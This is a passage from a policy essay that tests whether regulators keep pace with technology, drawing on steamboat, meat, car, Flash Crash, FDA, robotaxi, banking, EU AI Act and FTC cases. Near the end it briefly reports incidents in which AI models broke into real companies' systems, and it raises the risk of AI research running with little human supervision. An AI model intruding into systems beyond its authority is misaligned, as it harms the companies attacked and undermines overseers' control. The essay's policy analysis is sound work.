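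Even measures that require very little effort can fail. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced AI to report regularly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

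Governments can also lose capacity they already have. A reader commenting on an article in which Bullock (2026) restates the proposal pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president. The reader thought the ruling would make it very difficult to build up an expert staff at the agency.

Some governments have begun to adapt, however. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and has made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of its targets. California and New York have passed transparency laws, while Congress has not. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, according to LawAI (2026), the research organisation where Winter and Bullock work. The decision came about two years after Germany agreed to the idea at a summit in Seoul, and the institute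 still has to be built. These cases suggest that a government can begin with a small team and a modest budget, but should expect delays.

Most of this new capacity does more to help governments notice what is happening than to give them the power to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal because a government might abuse them, and they cite the Department of War's attempts to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Critics worry that even a modest agency would look for things to regulate, and Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians must supervise it. These precautions are reasonable, but in *AI 2027* officials know about the dangerous system and still fail to stop it. An institute that tests models also can't replace a hospital's old computers.

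### What the evidence has to settle

Much of the argument now turns on four questions about what governments have done and could do:

- **Time.** Do rules usually arrive before most people are using a technology, and if not, how late are they? Narayanan and Kapoor need the delay to be shorter than the decades they expect diffusion to take.
- **Regulators' competence.** When an agency has had both time and legal power, has it understood the AI products in its field and caught the dangerous ones? If it hasn't, slower adoption won't help much.
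- **Investment before harm.** Have governments paid for defences before a disaster, and kept paying when nothing happened? Yudkowsky's complaint about the years after Covid suggests not, but vaccines, flood barriers and building codes are part of the record too.
- **The demands of the alternative.** Would restricting access to AI need less money, expertise and cooperation than making society resilient? If it needs as much, weak government is a problem for every policy and gives no reason to prefer restriction.

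## Whether rules have kept pace with adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor list several industries that cut corners on safety until governments stopped them. How long that took is a rough test of the hope that regulators will have enough time with AI. The simplest measure is the time between the first serious harm and a rule that addressed it.

### Steamboats, meat and cars

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came nine years later, on a trial run in Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. According to a marine-safety history from the U.S. Department of Defense, members of Congress suggested stationing federal inspectors along the rivers but thought the problem was mostly one for science. Charleston ordered its own inspections after a steamer sank in 1837, killing 95 passengers, but they did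 little good because steamboats soon left the city.

In 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up with more than 300 people aboard, and 117 survived. That year the U.S. Congress passed a law that had federal judges appoint inspectors with no stake in making boilers. But the inspectors examined a boat only "when called upon for that purpose", and then gave the owner a certificate. Otherwise the law relied largely on prosecuting negligent crews after people had died.

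Congress's earlier steamboat law did not stop boiler explosions. In the eight months before Congress tried again in 1852, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Under the new law, a passenger steamboat could not get a licence or other papers until it complied. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the other changes, which included reform of the engineers' profession, new safety devices and a permanent inspection service. The 1852 law came 36 years after the first deadly explosion.

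The economic history *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* uses statistics on explosions, deaths and traffic to confirm that the 1852 law cut explosions sharply at first and the 1838 law did not. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, with or without a law. Federal research on why boilers burst may have done more for safety than federal rules did. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should fund evidence early.

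The start of the harm is harder to date for meat, because nobody could count the people bad meat had killed. Starting in 1879, several European countries banned American pork for fear of trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Congress responded in 1890 and 1891 with inspection laws meant mainly to win back foreign customers. It passed a strong law to protect Americans in June 1906, four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the Chicago packing houses. Under that law, a plant couldn't sell meat across state lines until a federal inspector had passed it. The law came 27 years after the first European ban.

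Safety rules took longest for cars. A car killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899, and by 1925 road deaths exceeded 20,000 a year. The states licensed drivers and set speed limits, but nobody made carmakers build safer cars until Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, 67 years after the first death and about 40 years after the scale of the problem was obvious. When President Johnson signed it, he put the century's road deaths at more than 1.5 million. As with boilers, safety had been improving anyway, with deaths per mile down by more than three quarters since the early 1920s.

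Unlike the 1838 law, the laws of 1852, 1906 and 1966 let the government stop a business before anyone got hurt, instead of having to prove negligence afterwards. A steamboat that failed inspection couldn't get its papers, a packing house that failed couldn't ship its beef, and a carmaker couldn't sell a model that broke the federal standards.

All of this happened after the technology had spread. Steamboats already dominated the Mississippi in 1852, and most American families had owned a car since about 1930. Regulators took decades to act, so these cases are evidence against the idea that slow diffusion by itself gives them enough time.

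But in 1816 the United States had no steamboat inspectors and hardly any federal regulators of any kind, so much of the delay came from deciding whether safety was the government's business at all. Today, medicines agencies and aviation authorities already have staff and legal powers. A better test is a case in which a regulator already existed when the new technology went wrong.

### The Flash Crash

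Narayanan and Kapoor offer such a case. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares collapsed within minutes and then recovered. Automated trading probably played a part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had regulated the market since 1934, already had "circuit breakers" that would halt the whole market in a crash, but none of them tripped that day.

The SEC (2010) approved the first fix on 10 June, only five weeks after the crash. The new rules paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five, and exchanges could start applying them the next day. The rules covered only the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index and were due to expire in December. In a second decision in September, the SEC (2010) extended them to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some exchange-traded funds.

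These pauses began only after somebody had traded at a bad price, so the exchanges designed a replacement called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around each share's recent price and blocks any trade outside it. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band, trading pauses, so that a price can still move a long way for a good reason. More than 90% of episodes at the edge of the band end in under five seconds.

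According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), the exchanges filed the plan in April 2011, the SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, and it began on 8 April 2013. The SEC extended the pilot six times and made it permanent in April 2019, almost nine years after the crash.

Investors had the protection from 2013, so the nine years were less serious than they sound. The long pilot also let the exchanges find mistakes. Their method for calculating some opening prices caused needless pauses, and the number of pauses dropped after they changed it. A turbulent morning in August 2015 exposed problems with how trading restarted, and the exchanges had fixes in place by November 2017. The SEC cites studies showing that exchanges had to cancel fewer trades under the bands and that extreme, short-lived price swings became less common. One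 study found more pauses and cancelled trades in some smaller shares, but it predates the change in how opening prices were calculated.

Finding out what had happened was much harder than preventing a repeat. Crenshaw (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that the staff had to piece together data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day from many separate sources. The planned remedy was a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order in American shares and options from start to finish.

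The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, only 20 days after the crash. The timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) then becomes rather painful to read:

- July 2012: the SEC adopts the rule, which tells the exchanges to design the system together.
- September 2014: the exchanges submit a plan, which they replace five months later.
- November 2016: the SEC approves the plan.
- January 2017: the exchanges choose a company to build the database.
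- February 2019: they choose a different one.

On 15 July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the system was fully in place. It had taken over 14 years.

The audit trail also cost far more than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted over $248 million for 2025, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Trading volume had grown well beyond the forecast. Because of privacy concerns, the SEC let the exchanges remove investors' personal details, so its investigators still rely partly on a request system from the late 1980s that the audit trail might have made unnecessary. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the 2012 rule, take over the database and ask Congress to pay for it, according to Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail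 to cut costs*.

| Measure | Harm begins | Measure working | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steamboat law (little effect) | 1816 | 1838 | 22 years |
| Second steamboat law | 1816 | 1852 | 36 years |
| Federal meat inspection | 1879 | 1906 | 27 years |
| Federal car safety law | 1899 | 1966 | 67 years |
| Trading pauses | May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Price bands | May 2010 | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
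| Market-wide audit trail | May 2010 | July 2024 | 14 years 2 months |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to call the trading curbs a success, and a critic who points to the audit trail is right too. Within five weeks of the same crash, the same regulator had proposed the audit trail and approved the exchanges' plan for pauses. The pauses required less knowledge and less building than the audit trail did. A pause works whatever caused the fall in prices, and the exchanges could already switch off trading. The audit trail needed thousands of firms to report in a common format and the exchanges, which compete with one another, to agree on a design and on who would pay.

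Some AI rules would resemble the pause. An agency could order a hospital to stop using a faulty diagnostic tool without first understanding the fault. Rules that depend on tracing what thousands of AI agents did across many companies' systems would be much more like the audit trail. This is a worry for the resilience programme, because early-warning systems and incident reporting mostly depend on such tracing.

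The speed of the first fix also depended on some luck. Prices recovered on their own, and the exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades. The exchanges had also proposed the pauses themselves, so the SEC didn't have to force them to accept the change. Even so, the rule came after high-frequency trading was already widespread. In January 2010 the SEC had noted that, by most estimates, high-frequency traders accounted for at least half of all share trading.

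### Harms that never got a rule

The table includes only industries that ended up with a rule. Harms that governments never dealt with have no date to put in the last column, so they tend to be left out of this kind of history, which can make governments look quicker to respond than they are.

The effect can be large. Suppose governments regulated five harms after 20 years each, while another five still have no rule after 40. Someone who studies only the first group will find an average delay of 20 years, but the average for all ten is at least 30 years and still rising. Social media is the obvious candidate for the second group. Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for including it on their list, since it is the only case there that hadn't worked out.

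There are also biases the other way. Measuring delay from the first serious harm means that no government can count as early. A table of delays would therefore leave out the safety guidelines that American health officials issued for gene-splicing experiments in 1976, before anyone was known to have been hurt by one. It would also leave out any danger that engineers removed without a law, as they were on their way to doing with boilers.

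It is hard to say how these biases balance out, and I doubt that collecting more famous cases would settle it. The evidence on AI has the same problem. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms, draws on news reports, so it contains what journalists found newsworthy. A regulator who relied on it would quickly learn about a chatbot that insulted someone famous, but might never learn about a benefits office whose service slowly got worse.

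### How far AI has spread

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day.

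Regulators did not act before most workers tried AI, but they can still act before most workers depend on it. They are in a better position than steamboat inspectors were in 1852, though it is less clear how long that will last. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive while a chatbot may be free, and that AI may have spread more slowly than computers did when measured by hours of use.

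The high rate of AI use among computing firms matters more than one would expect from the number of firms, because they write software for everyone else. The Census would correctly count a hospital that has never bought an AI product as a non-user, but the hospital may still run a records system that a supplier wrote largely with AI.

The normal-technology argument depends above all on AI use in high-stakes tasks, but neither survey figure distinguishes nurses who use AI to check a drug dose from those who use it to reword an email. The direct evidence on high-stakes use is older and inconsistent. The two surveys of doctors mentioned earlier gave very different figures for chatbot use. Narayanan and Kapoor's review of prediction tools covered institutions' official software, which leaves out AI that doctors use on their own phones. Narayanan and Kapoor say more research on these delays would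 help.

This leaves their central claim about adoption plausible but poorly measured. A government that wanted to rely on it should at least ask hospitals, courts and banks every few months what their staff use AI for, how often, and whether anyone checks the answers. These surveys would cost little compared with the audit trail.

### Two clocks

People who expect AI to outrun governments usually look at what models can do, which is changing much faster than what people do with them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks, mostly in software, with the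 length doubling about every 3.6 months.

The SEC needed almost 26 months to turn its audit-trail proposal into a rule, which is quick for a major American regulation. Take a round two years. The growth in task length over that time would be:

2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 2^6.7 ≈ 100

An agency that began drafting when models could do 27-hour tasks would finish when they could do 2,700-hour tasks, well over a year's work for one person. This is only an extrapolation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths were much less certain. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the two-year rise between 67-fold and 170-fold, but a bigger risk is that the trend won't last.

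Narayanan and Kapoor would compare the pace of rules with the pace of adoption rather than of model improvement, because a better model changes nothing in a hospital until somebody there uses it. They also doubt that tests show how useful a model is, because in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professionals' everyday work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work consists of judgements with no single correct answer.

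METR's own results give them some support. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said in the article that he wasn't surprised. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. A hundredfold rise in METR's measure could therefore mean a modest change in the work that a medicines agency or a bar association supervises.

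This is a good argument for medicine and law, but it doesn't carry over to misuse. Hacking is one of the easiest tasks to score, since the attacker either gets into the hospital's computers or doesn't. It is also software work, which is what METR mostly measures. As Narayanan and Kapoor accept, an attacker also doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving is therefore close to the right timescale for anyone writing rules about cyberattacks.

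The same goes for AI that AI companies use themselves. A company that develops a model is also its first user, and it has expert staff, needs no purchasing approval and has strong reasons to move quickly, so there is almost none of the usual delay between invention and use. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation in AI research to increase gradually, and so far it may have, but the effects are no longer small. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's recent findings that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might still have to wait for enough computing power to run their experiments.

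The findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that it had left things out. Staff at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

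Anthropic's reason may well be a good one, but it means that people outside the company can't check the evidence where adoption is probably fastest. After the Flash Crash, the SEC could demand the trading records. A government that wanted to regulate AI research inside companies would need a similar power before it could start the two years of drafting.

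## How sector regulators have handled AI so far

Medical devices, cars and banks already had regulators when AI reached them, whereas steamboats had none when they were introduced. Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on these existing regulators, so how they have handled AI so far is a fair test of how much governments would benefit from extra time.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Most AI devices count as moderate risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that these usually reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For example, the maker of a program that spots possible strokes on brain scans can compare it with an older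 program that does the same. High-risk devices need their own clinical evidence.

The FDA authorised the first device on its list of AI-based medical devices in 1995, and by September 2026 the list had 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

There is little trial evidence on how well these devices work. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device on the list in December 2025. They could link only 34 devices to registered trials. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Only three mainly measured results that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or serious illness. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059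 of the devices, they found three trials of any kind.

These numbers somewhat understate the evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some that hospitals ran later. They also point out that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. A program that measures the width of an artery may not need a trial to show that it saves lives. But other researchers who used different methods also found little evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found a randomised trial reported for only six.

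The 510(k) route can also carry a lack of testing from one product to the next. If the older stroke program got onto the market by resembling a still older one, perhaps nobody has ever tested any of the three on patients.

Recalls give some idea of whether clinical testing matters. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. Some of that difference may have other causes. For instance, devices that combined software with equipment were recalled far more often than software alone. After allowing for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices whose study information was missing had a 39% higher risk of recall, with a plausible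 range from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Clinical studies probably help, but it is not known by how much.

A low recall rate can mean either that devices work well or that nobody has checked them for faults. Epic's unreliable sepsis tool reached more than half of American hospitals without FDA review. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA review, provided that the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. This exemption makes sense for a program that quotes a dosing guideline, but less sense for a risk score that a doctor has no practical way to check.

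In January 2026 the FDA further loosened its approach to such software. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, describes the change as an attempt to encourage adoption of AI health products. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency now intends not to enforce its device rules against some software that makes recommendations to doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA as one of the things that slow high-stakes AI, but in this case it deliberately relaxed its oversight.

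### Devices that change after approval

The FDA's system is designed for devices that change little once they are on sale. AI developers often want to retrain a model on new data, but under the ordinary rules a significant change can require a new application.

The FDA's answer is a "predetermined change control plan". Suppose a company expects hospitals to buy a new kind of scanner next year. In its original application, it can describe how it will retrain its software for that scanner and what tests the new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the change without applying again. This is a good solution, and it came from the regulator itself, but it took years. The FDA proposed it in 2019, Congress authorised it in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on using it for AI devices in August 2025.

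A plan covers only changes that the company foresaw, and developers of innovative AI often can't predict changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article about European law. A plan also doesn't show when a model has become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring real-world performance, and Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new powers to do so. In October 2026, the agency's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives was still on its list of documents to finish, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

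Generative AI is further behind, and by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used it. An FDA discussion paper published in August suggested assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with competence tests and then with confirmation in the clinic. The agency accepted comments until 19 October.

The FDA's caution seems reasonable for a technology that can make up a diagnosis. But it affects only companies that present their product as a medical device, and doctors already use general chatbots whose makers never applied to the FDA.

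### Fewer people, more applications

The Trump administration cut the FDA's staff in 2025, and many other employees left. The agency as a whole lost about 21% of its workforce, more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, MedTech Dive reports. Its device centre left the number of staff out of its 2025 annual report, so the 2025 figure below is an estimate that reduces the 2024 total by about 22%, the loss ProPublica reported.

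| FDA device centre | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,260 | about 1,760 |
| Submissions received | 20,727 | 21,780 |
| Novel devices authorised | 120 | 124 |
| Guidance documents issued | 38 | 21 |

On these figures, submissions per employee rose by roughly a third, from about 9.2 to 12.4. The centre still expected to meet its targets for review times. It also sent 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall notices, more than in the previous year. The cuts did not stop the agency working, at least in the first year.

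The damage is easier to see in work that has no deadline. The number of guidance documents nearly halved, though partly because the administration wanted less regulation. Lawyers told MedTech Dive that the FDA's letters about problems with an application had become less detailed. The agency advised one company on how to analyse its AI's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reported that the first firings, in February 2025, reduced the teams working on AI and digital health. The agency soon called back many of the fired reviewers, according to RAPS's *FDA rehires some laid off staff*, but a former official said it takes two to three years to train a new one.

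The FDA can still review new stroke software by comparing it with older stroke software. But deciding how to test a medical chatbot requires experienced staff with time to work on the problem, and the FDA has fewer of them than it did when these chatbots first appeared.

### Driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that American policymakers "exercised foresight" on self-driving cars. They praise the light regulation and the division of responsibility among several regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, while states decide who may drive on their roads.

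Regulators did anticipate some problems. California had rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2014, years before any company offered a large driverless taxi service. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The reports help officials notice problems, but they don't produce perfect statistics, since NHTSA warns that more than one company may report the same crash and that their accounts may differ. In May 2026 the agency began investigating Avride, whose cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or failing to respond properly to things in front of them. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says the investigation followed a review of video and of the reports Avride had filed under the order.

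An amendment that took effect in June 2025 weakened the order slightly by ending a requirement to report some crashes within one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies now have up to five days. The extra time probably matters little for spotting a pattern over several months, but it matters more if a fault is likely to injure somebody else the next day.

The most famous test of the system involved Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later. It said the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation about a week earlier, but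 the state was the first to take the cars off the road.

The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the threat of losing a licence keeps companies careful. However, having several regulators doesn't guarantee caution. Another California agency had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in San Francisco that August, despite objections from the city's fire chief.

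Waymo is a harder test because its safety record is better. In 2025 its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November and issued a recall that December. A software recall can be done without bringing the cars to a garage. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was in place.

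Regulators often forget to check whether a remedy worked, so NHTSA deserves some credit for opening an inquiry. But it did so almost a year after the update, and any remaining problem could have endangered children getting off school buses in the meantime. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

Construction zones caused a second problem. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026, after several of its cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. In November, California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that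 was slowing traffic. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo filed two more federal recalls days after California banned robotaxis from freeways (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police directing traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy.

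California therefore acted first in both cases. The federal agency, NHTSA, was also losing staff. *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (Ionescu, 2025) reported in February 2025 that it was losing almost half of the team that oversees driverless cars. By that July, it was set to lose more than a quarter of its entire staff (Claims Journal, 2025). It has kept opening investigations since, so the cuts didn't stop it from noticing problems, but they can't have made it faster.

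### A brake test without a driving test

Federal law has no equivalent of a driving test for driverless cars. Carmakers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, which mostly cover the vehicle itself rather than how it drives. Much of NHTSA's recent work has gone into removing requirements that make no sense without a human driver, such as the one for windscreen wipers. The brake standard it proposed in June 2026 would require a driverless car to stop within the same distance as any other car, but wouldn't cover whether the software brakes when it should.

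In its last days, the Biden administration proposed a voluntary programme under which NHTSA would look more closely at automated-driving software, but the agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Congress was still considering in mid-2026, would require NHTSA to write safety rules for automated driving. The agency last updated its guidance on automated driving in 2020, although it has promised a new version.

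Policymakers foresaw that they would need information and a way to stop a dangerous company, and both have proved useful. They didn't set a standard for good driving before thousands of driverless cars were on the road. A state official can ban a car from the freeway after it enters a construction site, but no federal rule required the company to show beforehand that its cars wouldn't do this.

Having several regulators has worked well, because one could act while another was still investigating. Congress might weaken that protection through a bill that a House committee approved in May 2026. The bill would set federal safety requirements for driverless trucks and let the federal truck-safety agency override certain state rules. This would spare companies a lot of duplicated paperwork if the federal requirements are good, but states would have less power to make up for them if they are weak.

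### Banks and software flaws

Bank supervisors face a different problem, because a model that can find software flaws at scale threatens a bank even if the bank has never used AI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos made this problem urgent. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell reportedly called in the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model.

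Supervisors could get attention quickly by holding a meeting, and they also had strong powers over the banks. American banks already had to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to manage their technology risks and report major incidents. Supervisors can make the most important banks hire testers to attack their live systems at least once every three years. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep important services, such as payments, within set limits during a severe disruption.

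None of these rules depends on whether the attacker uses AI, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation should work. Officials made banks prepare for a break-in without having to predict Claude Mythos. Of the three sectors, finance probably comes closest to the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, partly because earlier crises and hacks had already forced governments to set up the necessary regulatory systems.

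Bank testing may be too infrequent to keep up with AI. A bank that passes its test in January may not face another for three years, while Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say public models are only months behind the most advanced. Supervisors can ask for more tests, but these require people to carry them out and fix the problems they find. In January 2026, a few months before Mythos, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI.

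Supervisors also have less power over companies and people outside the banks. They can punish a bank for careless security, as an American regulator did when it fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, a year after a hacker took the data of about 100 million people. They have some authority over the cloud companies and other suppliers that banks depend on, and the EU and Britain have recently extended theirs. But they can't make a volunteer fix the open-source program inside a bank's payment system, or require an AI company to give a small bank the same model it has given a large one, even if the small bank needs more help finding flaws in its systems.

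### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is probably the most ambitious attempt by any government to regulate AI before it causes harm. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as deciding whom to hire or who gets a loan. A company selling hiring software would have to manage the software's risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

The original proposal for the EU's AI Act showed good foresight about where AI might hurt people, but much less about what AI would look like. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem or sort job applications depending on what the user asks. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they added duties for the companies that make such models.

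The Act became law in August 2024. Duties for makers of general-purpose models, a late addition to the Act, began in August 2025. The main high-risk duties date from the original 2021 proposal and were due in August 2026. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, more than six years after the proposal, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

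The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies had lobbied for more time, which was reasonable because both gaps made the Act hard to comply with.

The EU had noticed the problem, chosen a response and given itself the legal power to act well before most governments had started, but the Act stalled at the fourth step. To name an authority, a ministry has to choose an office and pay for it, which it can do without knowing how AI will develop. The missed deadline is therefore stronger evidence of weak state capacity than the failure to predict ChatGPT.

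The delay also weakens one of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow high-stakes AI. Hiring software can spread through European companies for 16 more months before those requirements apply, so more employers will depend on it by the time enforcement begins. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply in the meantime.

Waiting might improve the rules. The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2025 that the AI Act risked being premature and could commit regulators to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. Medical devices may be one example. Under existing EU law and the Act, updating an AI device after sale may trigger a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell a model that never changes. The Commission has proposed letting them agree updates in advance, much as the FDA does. Patients could benefit if the EU uses the delay to make changes to the rules like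 this one, but if it only waits, the same unprepared offices will be short of time again in 2027.

### Using old powers on AI companies

Governments can sometimes regulate AI under existing law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long been able to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever a company sells. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had used this power to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The agency had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

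Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The FTC's demands for records from two of the leading AI developers are some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing institutions can cope. The incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems came to light during the summer, and the agency issued its demands within months. It didn't need Congress to define artificial intelligence first. The demands also cover the developers' internal work, and a company can't withhold a document just because its competitors might find it useful.

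But the FTC can act only against violations of existing law. If a company promised that its tests were secure when they weren't, the agency could argue that the company had deceived its customers. To count as unfair, a practice has to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. Suppose a company makes no such promise and uses an unreleased model to design the next one with very little supervision. That might be the most dangerous thing happening in AI that year, but it might not injure any customers until much later.

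The agency also issues no permit that it could suspend, which is how California stopped Cruise in 22 days. It can investigate, negotiate a settlement or bring a case, which may take years. It can't order every developer to pass a safety test before training a model, and it would struggle to act against a foreign company that publishes an open-weight model and has no office or money in the United States.

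## Whether governments build defences before the harm comes

Bank supervisors could already make banks prepare for a break-in before Claude Mythos became known. Hospitals, schools and town halls rarely have a supervisor with that power, or the money to comply with one, so they depend more on what governments pay for in advance. In their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that building resilience requires only competent ordinary policymaking, not extraordinary powers. Vitalik Buterin's defensive-acceleration view requires secure software, sensors and clean air to be in place before an attack. Governments have worked on both computer security and epidemics for decades, so we can check how well they prepare.

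### Old computers in Whitehall

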